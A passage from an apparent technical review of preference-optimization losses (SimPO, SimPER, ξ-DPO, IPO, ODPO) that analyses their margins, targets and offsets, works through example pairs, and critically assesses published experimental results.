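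The ablations, though, removed a required gap of 0.8 from Mistral-Base but only 0.12 from Mistral-Instruct, where the margin had raised the weight at equal averages only from 0.50 to 0.57. One would expect removing so small a margin to have a small effect. The tuning results are more informative. The search covered β of 2.0 and 2.5 and six values of γ between 0.3 and 1.6, and it selected the smallest required gap in that grid for Mistral-Instruct and the largest for Mistral-Base. A substantial margin therefore clearly helped Mistral-Base, while the best margin for Mistral-Instruct was close to zero.

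γ therefore accounts for most of SimPO's lead over DPO on Mistral-Base, where DPO scored 15.1%, but little of its lead on Mistral-Instruct, where DPO scored 26.8%.

Removing length normalization lowers the win rate more than removing the margin does, by 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct. Without normalization, the Mistral-Base model wrote long, repetitive answers, averaging 2,345 characters on AlpacaEval 2 against 1,868 with it. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability rose from 0.34 to 0.82. On training pairs whose winner was shorter than the loser, the model without normalization gave the loser the higher reward. Longer output can't fully explain the drop in win rate, because on Mistral-Instruct the answers became slightly shorter and the win rate fell even more.

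Some of the damage may come from scale. The example pair has a gap of −5 in total log-probability, so at β = 2.0 its u is −10, compared with 0.33 under SimPO. Gaps this large push the gradient weight to nearly 0 or nearly 1, and a γ of 1.6 makes little difference. Removing the division by length also changes the effects of β and γ, unless β is lowered at the same time.

### Raising γ too far

Meng and colleagues also trained a series of models with increasing γ. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising with γ, but the length-controlled win rate rose and then fell. As γ grew, the reward gaps spread over a wider range, and the average log-probability of the winning responses dropped.

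Reward accuracy and win rate can diverge because reward accuracy is measured on existing pairs, while win rate is measured on responses the model writes itself. A model can rank the pairs correctly just by making the losing responses very unlikely, but this doesn't determine which other responses become more likely. If the winning responses also become less likely, some of the lost probability must go to responses outside the training pairs. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between matching the true rewards and keeping the likelihoods well calibrated, but leave the question open. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but warn that collapse is possible in principle without a reference model.

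Wu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in win rate with a different loss. They kept SimPO's average log-probabilities but replaced the logistic curve with a hinge, and varied the required gap between 0 and 1. Each increase raised the mean gap over the training pairs, while the win rate peaked and then declined. The hinge stops widening a pair's gap once it meets the margin, so the decline doesn't depend on the logistic loss continuing to widen it slightly. Setting the required gap too wide seems to be enough to cause the decline.

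Fan and colleagues argue that the right γ depends on the dataset. They trained Pythia, an older model with 2.8 billion parameters, on pairs with small differences between winner and loser ("low-gap" data) and on pairs with large ones ("high-gap" data):

| Data | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap, win rate | 2 | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| High-gap, win rate | 10 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

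They conclude that low-gap data are far more sensitive to γ. But β differs between the two rows, and so does the required gap, γ/β. It is 3, 1.5 and 0.5 in the first row and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second. At a required gap of 3, the winner's typical token must be 20 times as probable as the loser's, and no run on high-gap data required a gap close to that. The collapse to 3.2% may be due more to γ/β than to the data. Neither row shows a problem where the two nearly overlap, at 0.5 and 0.6.

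### Why γ helps SimPO and not DPO

A fixed margin does not help DPO, which suggests that a margin is not useful in itself. When Meng and colleagues added a fixed margin γ to DPO, the length-controlled win rate went from 15.1% to 15.2% on Mistral-Base and from 26.8% to 23.0% on Mistral-Instruct. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) first tuned DPO's β and then raised the margin from zero. Performance fell steadily, and adding length normalization to DPO did not change the finding.

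Meng and colleagues point out that DPO already has a margin for each pair through its reference model. *RainbowPO* argues that γ in SimPO is not a "home advantage" but a substitute for a reference model, one that favours every winner by the same length-normalized ratio. *RainbowPO* also mixes this imagined reference with the real one and reports better results than with either alone.

Fan and colleagues use a similar identity, setting γ equal to the real reference model's gap, and infer that data with small gaps need a small γ. This is unlikely to explain the values people use, because they measured the initial model's gaps and found them centred on zero. A constant that summarized those gaps would also be close to zero, not 0.5 or 0.8. The imagined reference in *RainbowPO* avoids this problem only because its preferences come from the labels. So γ replaces the reference term in the loss,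 but it doesn't carry the same information or keep the model near its starting point.

γ may help SimPO for a more mundane reason. Average log-probabilities differ by fractions of a unit, and with β near 2 a gap of 0.8 is only 1.6 in u. DPO's summed log-probabilities reach large gaps much sooner. Adding γ keeps the gradient weights high for longer, so training continues to separate pairs whose weights would otherwise start to shrink. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation against the one in *RainbowPO*, for example by matching the total size of the updates with and without γ.

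### The cost of tuning, and two ways around it

Meng and colleagues concede that γ needs manual tuning and leave an automatic choice to future work. Their search ranges contain two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates, so a full grid would take 48 training runs. The corresponding grid for DPO, with three values of β, would take 12. SimPO's 20% saving per run doesn't make up for the extra runs, although someone who reuses published settings avoids most of the tuning.

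Reused settings may not transfer to other models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that SimPO ranked last among methods trained on fixed datasets when the models were small, but first at 7 billion parameters.

*RePO* removes β by using the hinge loss max(0, g − [a(y_w) − a(y_l)]), where g is the required gap. Up to an overall scale, this is the limit of SimPO's loss as β grows with γ/β fixed. On AlpacaEval 2, RePO reached win rates of 51.1% with Llama 3 and 66.6% with Gemma 2, close to SimPO with a large β. Wu and colleagues report that g = 0.5 works about as well as SimPO on three models, but that results are highly sensitive to g.

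**SimPER.** Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, remove β and γ altogether. Writing p(y) for the typical token probability e^(a(y)), their loss is simply

loss = p(y_l) − p(y_w)

For the example pair, this is 0.266 − 0.313, or about −0.05. The lowest possible value is −1, which occurs when the model assigns probability 1 to every token in the winner and probability 0 to the loser.

SimPER's loss has no logistic function and no gap between log-probabilities. Since the gradient of p is p times the gradient of its logarithm, the winner's average log-probability gets a weight of p(y_w) and the loser's gets a weight of p(y_l), each independent of the other. The loser is therefore pushed down less as it becomes less likely. In SimPO, both responses share one weight, so the loss can keep pushing down an already improbable loser as hard as it pushes up the winner. Xiao and colleagues found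 that the winners' likelihood fell less under SimPER than under SimPO at any of the settings they compared. However, SimPER gives little weight to a winner with a low probability, even if the model ranks the pair wrongly.

SimPER had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' setups: 22.4% against 21.5% on Mistral-Base, 37.8% against 32.1% on Mistral-Instruct, 25.2% against 22.0% on Llama-3-Base and 48.5% against 44.7% on Llama-3-Instruct. Xiao and colleagues also plot SimPO's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions graded from 1 to 10, to show how much it varies with γ. This plot is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, these methods' MT-Bench scores barely differ.

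Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the Mistral-Instruct result. Their SimPER model reached 24.3%, against the 37.8% that Xiao and colleagues reported, and they take this as a sign that a margin is necessary. This inference is doubtful, because SimPO with γ = 0 has no margin either and scored 30.9% in the original ablation. Fan and colleagues also trained SimPER with the same learning rate as their own method, but a loss whose gradients have a different scale may need a different learning rate. The learning rate still has to be tuned even when the loss has no hyperparameters, and Meng and colleagues found that the best value varied between methods and greatly affected the results.

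**ξ-DPO.** Fan and colleagues keep a margin but express it as a ratio:

m = [a(y_w) − a(y_l)] / |a(y_w) + a(y_l)|

Multiplying both rewards by β would scale the numerator and denominator equally, so β cancels. Because both averages are negative or zero, m stays between −1 and 1. For the example pair, m is 0.165/2.485, or about 0.07. Averages of −1 and −3 give a ratio of 0.5, as do averages of −10 and −30, although the plain gaps are 2 and 20.

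The loss is the squared shortfall (ξ − m)² while m is below the target ξ, and almost flat above it. The training code treats the denominator as a constant during each update. At ξ = 0.35, a pair meets the target when the loser's average log-probability is about 2.1 times the winner's. For example, if the winner's typical token probability is 0.70, the loser's has to be about 0.48.

Fan and colleagues compute m for every training pair with the initial model and set ξ to a high percentile of those values, the 95th for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data. They classify a dataset by the scoring model that built it. A strong scoring model can tell similar responses apart, so they count its pairs as low-gap. Choosing ξ this way takes one pass over the data and no trial runs. The method beat SimPO in all four of their setups, by 1.9 to 3.3 points of length-controlled win rate. In a test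 on writing database queries, its accuracy was 69.0%, against 68.7% for SimPO with its original settings, so SimPO's need for tuning made little difference there.

Within the recommended ranges the percentile makes little difference. On the low-gap Llama 3 data, moving from the 95th to the 90th lowered the win rate from 57.5% to 56.4%. Choosing the wrong category is another matter:

| Data | Percentile for ξ | Length-controlled win rate |
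|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, low-gap | 95th | 57.5% |
| Llama 3, low-gap | 99.9th | 19.2% |
| Mistral, high-gap | 99.9th | 33.2% |
| Mistral, high-gap | 95th | 29.3% |

The 19.2% is below the 24.0% that the Llama model scored before any preference training, and the model's output had become repetitive. The initial gaps, which are supposed to determine ξ, also don't show which category a dataset belongs to. The two Llama 3 datasets, one classed as high-gap and the other as low-gap, have nearly the same distribution. Their 95th percentiles are 0.33 and 0.35, their 99th percentiles are 0.60 and 0.64, and the slightly wider one is the "low-gap" set, but the rule gives them targets of 0.90 and 0.35. For a new dataset with an unfamiliar scoring model, someone would probably have to try both percentiles, which still takes far less compute than SimPO's grid.

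The flat part of the loss is essential. When Fan and colleagues removed it on the low-gap Llama 3 data, so that the squared loss also pulled gaps above ξ back down, the win rate fell from 57.5% to 21.7%. During training, the winners' rewards fell and the losers' rewards rose. A two-sided squared loss does not always perform this badly, since IPO also uses one and scored 40.6% in the same comparison.

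## The fixed regression target in IPO

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) arrived at IPO's fixed target by working out what DPO does when a preference looks certain.

### When a preference looks certain

If every judge prefers y_w to y_l, the best-fitting reward gap between the two responses is infinite. Dividing the gap by β leaves it infinite, so the best model under the KL penalty gives y_l zero probability, however large the finite β is.

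Few real preferences are unanimous, but they can look unanimous in small samples. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that 80% of judges would prefer. If only one judge sees the pair, the recorded preference is 100% for one response or the other. Three judges would all agree about 52% of the time. When the judgments are unanimous, DPO's exact solution gives the rejected response zero probability. With a single judge, there is a one-in-five chance that the rejected response is the one most people prefer.

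Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids this problem, even though it uses the same Bradley-Terry model, because it trains a separate reward model. Developers regularize that model, so it underfits the labels, its scores stay finite, and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the scores this way, although stopping training early helps somewhat.

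This argument is about the exact minimum of the loss, which no training run reaches. But it shows that, with one-sided labels, where training ends up depends on the learning rate and the number of steps rather than on β.

### Deriving the target

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective:

maximize E[Ψ(P(y beats y'))] − τ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the model being trained and y' from μ, the fixed distribution that produced the training responses. Ψ is any non-decreasing function of the preference probability, and τ plays the same role as β in DPO. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y beats y')) equals r(y) − r(y'). The objective is then the usual reward objective up to a constant, and DPO has the same solution.

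The log-odds have no upper limit and rise steeply as the win probability approaches 1. Raising the probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. IPO instead sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. Training then maximizes the model's average probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1.

The best model has the same exponential form as before:

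π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats μ)/τ)

where P(y beats μ) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. Comparing two responses gives

h*(y, y') = [P(y beats μ) − P(y' beats μ)]/τ

Both probabilities are between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1/τ, even when preferences are certain.

These averages are unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that single judgments can replace them. Let I be 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. If the two responses are independent draws from μ, the average of (h − I/τ)² differs from the squared error against the true h* only by a constant. Each recorded pair enters this loss twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the gap is h and its target is 1/τ. With the loser first, the gap is −h and its target is 0. Averaging the two gives

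½[(h − 1/τ)² + (−h)²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is constant, so the loss for one pair is

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

The published version multiplies this by τ, which leaves the minimum where it is. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, expand the square and drop the constants:

−log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)) + τh²

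The first term widens the gap with a constant force of 1, and the second opposes this with a force of 2τh, so the two balance at h = 1/(2τ).

At τ = 0.1 the target is 5. The example pair has a gap of h = 5, so its gradient under IPO is zero, whereas plain DPO at β = 0.1 gives it a weight of 0.378. If updates from other pairs pushed its gap to 8, IPO would reduce it toward 5 with a net force of 0.6, while DPO would keep widening it with a weight of 0.31.

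### Where a divided vote settles

Now suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B, and A wins a share p of many judgments. A squared loss with a target of 1 is lowest at a gap of 2p − 1, as in the earlier comparison of losses. With IPO's target of 1/(2τ), A's gap over B therefore settles at

h = (2p − 1)/(2τ)

For p = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, the gap settles at 3. DPO's settles at logit(0.8)/β, which is 13.9 at β = 0.1.

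This comparison exaggerates the difference, because equal values of τ and β don't regularize equally. When the vote is close to even, IPO's gap is (p − ½)/τ and DPO's is about 4(p − ½)/β, so τ = 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.4.

| Share preferring A (p) | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
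| 1 | 5 | infinite | infinite |

With matched parameters, the two methods nearly agree up to a majority of about 80%, then diverge as it approaches 100%. IPO gives every label the same target, but the gap it learns still reflects how often each response wins if several judges label the pair. With only one judgment per pair, every pair has a 100% majority and falls in the last row.

### Bandit experiments

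Azar and colleagues test their argument on bandit problems, in which the model is a list of probabilities for a few possible responses. They do not train any language models.

The simplest example in "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" has two responses, of which the first is always preferred, and a uniform reference policy. The paper uses τ for the regularization strength in both methods, although DPO's is usually written β. DPO's solution gives the first response a probability of 1 at every τ. IPO's gives it σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.993 at τ = 0.1, 0.622 at τ = 1 and 0.512 at τ = 10.

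One experiment compared DPO and IPO on three responses, with one recorded comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. Each setting had 10 runs with different random seeds, and each run took 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer. DPO put all the probability on a at every τ tested. IPO kept the probabilities near those of the reference policy when τ was large.

On this dataset, IPO gives every pair the same target gap, 1/(2τ), but the gap between a and c has to equal the sum of the other two, so the model cannot meet all three targets. The loss is smallest when the gap is 1/(3τ) for neighbouring pairs and 2/(3τ) for a and c. With a uniform reference, the probabilities of a, b and c are then 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1. IPO therefore also produces a nearly deterministic model when τ is small, but τ controls how close to deterministic it gets.

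Another set of runs includes a response, c, that never wins a comparison. Such responses are common when a dataset is small and the number of possible responses is huge. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove c's probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it only to a limit set by τ. The dataset they print for these runs cannot produce that result, because its only two records are a over b and b over a, which give neither loss any gradient for c. The actual runs presumably included a comparison that c lost.

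Their appendix shows that when a response appears in no comparison, IPO's loss has infinitely many minima, which give that response different probabilities. Nearly every possible output of a language model appears in no comparison. IPO's target limits the gap between two recorded responses, but it doesn't determine their total probability or how the rest is distributed among other responses.

The last experiment has four responses with partly circular preferences. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time and loses to the other two. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% preference. This explanation is doubtful because, if every pair is equally common and the reference is uniform, the exact minimum of DPO's loss ranks responses by their average win probability,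 as IPO's does. That average is 0.69 for the fourth response and 0.50 for the first. DPO's choice may instead reflect uneven sampling or incomplete training. The bandit results are stronger evidence that IPO keeps the model closer to its reference than that it finds better responses.

### The choice of comparisons

IPO's optimum depends on each response's average win probability against μ, so it also depends on which responses the developers compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this dependence assuming the true preference probabilities are known, so sampling noise cannot be its cause.

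No fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO will rank first a response that beats every other response head to head. Suppose that A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 99% of the time. If all three are equally common in the data, A's average win probability against a sampled response is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, so IPO ranks B above A even though B loses to A more often than not. A comes first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the sampled responses.

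Sampling does not change the ranking when preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model has this property. Sampling still affects the size of the gaps. Chen and colleagues show that, under further conditions, sampling more comparisons from highly ranked responses widens the gaps between them. DPO's optimal gap for a pair, logit(p)/β, does not depend on sampling as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds.

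The effect can compound when developers train in rounds, with each new model supplying the next round's responses and reference. In theory, circular preferences can make the model oscillate, and strongly transitive ones can make it collapse onto a single response. Chen and colleagues simulated these updates on 118 circular and 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences, each covering four responses from a human-rated dataset. Both problems worsened with stronger updates, more sampling from the current model, and a reference that tracked that model more closely. DPO behaved similarly in their simulations, so a bounded target does not prevent either failure.

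### Near-ties, clear preferences and wrong rankings

When each pair has only one judgment, IPO's target is too high for close calls. At τ = 0.1, a response that 55% of judges prefer should have a gap of 0.5, but a single vote sets the target at 5 or −5, depending on which response it favours. For a 99% preference the correct gap is 4.9, so a target of 5 is nearly right. Two news summaries of almost equal quality and two answers about mixing bleach with ammonia would have the same target, a 148-fold increase in the winner's odds over the loser relative to the reference model.

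A language model doesn't fit every pair separately, which reduces this problem. If many similar near-ties have labels in both directions, the model may learn a gap close to the average of their targets, which is the graded value (2p − 1)/(2τ). The more closely a model fits individual labels, the less this averaging helps. A mislabelled pair does limited damage under IPO because its gap is pulled to −5 rather than towards minus infinity, but nothing in the loss identifies the label as wrong.

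The target can also be too low. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* separates the trained model's own log-probability gap from the reference's. At zero IPO loss,

log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + 1/(2τ)

If the reference favours the loser by more than 1/(2τ), a model that fits the pair perfectly still ranks the loser higher. In the example pair, the reference's log-probability gap is −10. Once the trained model reaches the target of 5, its gap is −5, so the loser is still about 148 times as likely as the winner, even though the loss on this pair is zero. Correcting the ranking would take a τ below 0.05, which would also raise the target for every other pair, including the near-ties. The paper suggests setting a separate margin for each pair based on the reference's log-ratio.

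DPO has no such ceiling, but in practice it rarely corrects these pairs either. In the same paper's experiments with Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly when validation loss was lowest. IPO's ceiling is therefore less of a disadvantage in practice than a comparison of the two exact solutions implies.

### Squared and logistic losses on summaries

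Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic loss with the squared loss (βh − 1)², which is IPO with a target of 1/β, on summarizing Reddit posts. They started from a 770-million-parameter T5 model already trained on human-written summaries and ran each loss for 20,000 steps, with 32 pairs per step. At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the trained model's summaries with the initial model's. They tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each loss. They report the logistic loss at 0.1, its best value, and the squared loss at 0.5, because its results hardly varied with β.

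Both losses improved the summaries at a similar rate at first. Summary quality peaked at about 2,000 steps with both, then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed near its peak with the squared loss.

| End of training, with reference model | Logistic loss (DPO) | Squared loss (IPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap h in the last batch | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Curvature of the loss at that gap | 0.00066 | 2.0 |

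Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model can be from the best one, and the bound loosens as the loss's curvature falls. Where a loss is nearly flat, very different gaps have almost the same loss, so a low loss is weak evidence that the gap is right. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The log-probabilities of winners and losers fell under both losses, but much less under the squared loss.

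A gap of 73 is consistent with the certainty argument for one-sided labels, and the collapse came as the gaps grew. The model probably did not have to memorize its data for this to happen. Calandriello and colleagues count 92,820 comparisons in the training set for this task. The model trained with the logistic loss peaked after 64,000 pairs, so if Agarwal and colleagues used the full set, it peaked before seeing every pair once. The squared loss did not hold gaps at the target. At β = 0.5, the average gap at the end was more than twice the target of 2.

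Much of the squared loss's advantage comes from training long past the peak, so a developer who stopped DPO at 2,000 steps would lose less than the gap in final scores. The range of β may also matter. Agarwal and colleagues tested values only up to 1.0, while the logistic loss did best at 10 in Tang and colleagues' summarization runs. Within the narrower range, though, the logistic loss did best at the lowest value. Agarwal and colleagues also included a preference for "very short" summaries in their judge's instructions, which could favour one loss for reasons unrelated to quality.

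Calandriello and colleagues tested an online version, in which the model generates two new summaries for each article and a separate preference model estimates the probability p that one beats the other. They weight the losses for the two possible orderings by p and 1 − p, so the labels are no longer one-sided and the IPO loss pulls each pair's gap towards the graded value (2p − 1)/(2τ) instead of the full target. In comparisons judged by PaLM 2, online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across pairs of training runs. DPO also had graded probabilities in this test, so protection from falsely certain labels can't fully explain IPO's advantage.

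They also varied τ from 0.1 to 10. The two methods behaved similarly at small values, but IPO's score fell much faster as τ increased. Part of this difference arises because β and τ are on different scales. When preferences are split almost evenly, DPO needs a β about four times as large as τ for the same regularization. At τ = 10, IPO's target is only 0.05, which leaves the model almost no room to change.

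### Length averaging in software

The gap h in Azar and colleagues' loss uses the log-probability of the whole response, summed over its tokens, as does the loss in Calandriello and colleagues' follow-up. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for a popular open-source training library, states that its IPO loss instead averages the log-probabilities over a response's tokens, and attributes this to the IPO paper, which contains no such averaging.

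Averaging the log-ratios over tokens makes the target much harder to reach at the same τ. In the example pair, the winner has 50 tokens and a log-ratio of +2, or 0.04 per token. The loser has 40 tokens and a log-ratio of −3, or −0.075 per token. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 under both losses. The pair's original gap of 5 meets it, but the averaged gap of 0.115 is only about 2% of it.

For this pair, the target is also almost impossible to reach without making the loser very improbable. The reference gives the winner an average log-probability of −1.2 per token, which can rise by at most 1.2 because no log-probability exceeds zero. The loser's average would therefore have to fall by at least 3.8, from −1.25 to −5.05, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.6%. While pairs are still far below the target, the loss is nearly linear and pushes them all apart with nearly the same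 gradient, so the stopping point that distinguishes IPO from DPO has little effect. For the averaged target to match the example pair's current log-ratio difference, τ would have to be about 4.35.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens makes the target treat short and long answers alike, as SimPO's margin does. With summed log-probabilities, a target of 5 requires a large change per token in a ten-token answer and a very small one in a 500-token answer. But the derivation of IPO doesn't apply to the averaged loss, because once each log-ratio is divided by a different length, h no longer has the relation to the best model's probabilities that the derivation relies on.

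The current documentation is unclear about whether IPO averages log-probabilities over tokens. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists IPO without mentioning averaging and offers length-normalized DPO as a separate option. A 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the IPO loss for another trainer in the library as using length-normalized log-probabilities. The same τ can therefore set a modest target or one that is practically out of reach, so published IPO win rates are hard to compare unless the code is available.

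## Score-based offsets in ODPO

ODPO replaces the fixed amounts in SimPO and IPO with an offset that grows with the difference between the two responses' quality scores:

loss = −log σ(u − Δ), where Δ = α · f(s(x, y_w) − s(x, y_l))

Here s is a score from outside the model, f is an increasing function, and α sets the strength of the offset. With α = 0, the loss is plain DPO. The score can come from a classifier, an automatic test or a human rating, or annotators can grade the difference between two responses directly. Each pair's offset stays constant during training, so training takes as long as with DPO.

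### The noise argument

Amini and colleagues motivate the loss by adding independent noise to each implicit reward. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. Let r_w and r_l be the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser. If the winner's noisy reward is m, the loser's is lower with probability exp(−e^(r_l − m)). Averaging over the distribution of m gives e^(r_w)/(e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability σ(u) with u = r_w − r_l.

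The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, so the result extends to any threshold t:

P(noisy gap > t) = σ(u − t)

DPO maximizes the probability that the noisy reward gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses exceeds 0, while ODPO maximizes the probability that it exceeds an offset Δ. The noise in the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so an offset of 1 is fairly modest.

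The theorem holds for every threshold, so it gives no guidance on how to turn scores into offsets. It also treats the offset as a minimum. If the scores showed that the noisy gap was exactly Δ, the likelihood would be the logistic density at that point, σ(u − Δ) · σ(Δ − u), which is greatest at u = Δ. Training on that likelihood would narrow gaps above Δ and widen gaps below it, whereas ODPO only widens gaps.

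### What the logarithm does

In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set α = 1 and use the natural logarithm for f. If g is the difference between the two scores, then Δ = log g, and the loss and its gradient weight simplify to

loss = log(1 + g · e^(−u))

weight = g/(g + e^u)

At the start of training, u is 0, so the weight is g/(1 + g). A score gap of 1 gives the same weights as plain DPO.

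| Score gap g | Offset log g | Weight at u = 0 | Weight at u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The news summary pair has a score gap g of 0.5 and the cleaning product pair has a gap of 8, so the cleaning pair starts with 2.7 times the weight of the summary pair. As training widens the implicit reward gap u of both pairs, each weight gets close to g · e^(−u), so at equal u the ratio of the weights rises toward 8/0.5 = 16.

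The logarithm is negative when g is below 1, so for such pairs the loss requires less than plain DPO does. At g = 0.1, the weight falls below one half as soon as the loser leads by less than 2.3. This differs from the usual description of ODPO, in which the winner must lead by some positive amount, and from softmax-margin, whose costs are never negative. It is still a sensible way to treat near-ties, because the weight approaches zero as g does, so a pair with almost equal scores has almost no effect on the model.

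However, whether a gap counts as small depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by a constant c adds log c to every offset, which acts as a fixed margin on top of the graded part. Converting scores from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale adds 4.6, enough to make nearly all offsets positive and push most starting weights close to 1.

### Sentiment and toxicity

In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 IMDB reviews, gave it the openings of 10,000 reviews, and had it write two continuations of each. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the one with the higher score in each pair was the winner. They trained on 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 pairs, with 14 values of β between 0.1 and 5.

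Under the scoring rule, only pairs with the same sentiment had negative offsets. A continuation the classifier judged negative scored 1 − p(negative), which is at most 0.5, and one it judged positive scored 1 + p(positive), which is at least 1.5. The scores of two continuations with the same sentiment therefore differed by at most 0.5, which made their offset −0.69 or lower. With opposite sentiments, the scores differed by between 1 and 2, and the offset was between 0 and 0.69.

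Amini and colleagues don't report how many pairs were of each kind, but their sampling method limits the possible split. If a prompt leads to a positive continuation with probability q, two independent continuations have opposite sentiments with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. So at least about half of the pairs should have had negative offsets. Those pairs had starting weights of at most 0.33, while the others had starting weights between 0.50 and 0.67. This makes the average starting weight no higher than DPO's, so any advantage for ODPO in this experiment came from how it divided the weight among pairs.

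Amini and colleagues measured the average probability of positive sentiment on 256 test prompts, and the KL divergence from the initial model. They then found the Pareto front, the set of runs that no other run beat on both measures. At all three dataset sizes, most or all of the runs on the front used ODPO, and its lead was clearest with 5,000 pairs. They also report averages at β = 0.5, with 90% confidence intervals:

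| Pairs | DPO, positive sentiment | ODPO, positive sentiment | DPO, KL | ODPO, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) | 0.76 (0.75–0.78) | 0.39 (0.37–0.40) | 0.35 (0.32–0.39) |
| 7,500 | 0.83 (0.82–0.84) | 0.87 (0.87–0.88) | 4.13 (3.42–5.27) | 3.09 (2.43–4.04) |
| 10,000 | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) | 32.3 (27.6–36.7) | 18.7 (12.2–29.7) |

ODPO's sentiment scores are three or four points higher than DPO's, and the intervals don't overlap. The KL intervals overlap at every dataset size, so the evidence that ODPO also stays closer to the initial model is weaker. Both methods moved much further from that model as the data grew, although β stayed at 0.5. This would be expected with one-sided labels, since neither loss has a finite minimum on them.

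In their second experiment, Amini and colleagues tried to make GPT-neo-2.7b less toxic. They took 10,000 prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. They again built pairs from the model's own outputs and used the logarithm of the reward difference as the offset, with six values of β between 0.05 and 0.5.

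With 8,000 or 9,000 preference pairs, every run on the Pareto front used ODPO. The best ODPO runs cut toxicity almost in half, while DPO barely reduced it at any β. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to ODPO, whose share of the front fell to 57%, which could mean four of seven runs.

Oddly, DPO goes from almost no effect to nearly matching ODPO with only 11% more data. DPO may have been learning more slowly, in which case a longer run or a higher learning rate would have closed much of the gap at 9,000 pairs too. Amini and colleagues varied β and the amount of data but report no search over learning rates.

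For toxicity, the paper names the classifier but gives no formula for the reward. If the reward was a plain probability, no gap could exceed 1, so no pair had a positive offset and every starting weight was at most 0.5. If it followed the sentiment formula, at least about half of the offsets were again negative. Under either formula, ODPO's average starting weight was no higher than DPO's, yet ODPO changed the model more. One plausible reason is that updates from near-ties point in inconsistent directions, so reducing their weight leaves a clearer signal. Optimizers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, would then largely compensate for the smaller weights.

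### Summaries and sampling error

The third experiment used human scores. Annotators had rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, and Amini and colleagues paired summaries of the same post that had different overall ratings. They used 20,000 posts from two relationship forums to train a version of GPT-J (six billion parameters) already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Both methods used β = 0.5.

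For one task, *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* describes the offset as the "log difference" between the two ratings. This could mean log(s_w − s_l), which would fit the paper's general formula, or log s_w − log s_l, which the paper tests separately on movie reviews. The instructions for rycolab's *ODPO*, the code released with the paper, give β = 0.5 and a default α of 1 for the task with the "log difference" offset, but no formula for the offset.

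| Ratings | Log of the difference | Difference of the logs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 6 and 3 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 7 and 1 | 1.79 | 1.95 |

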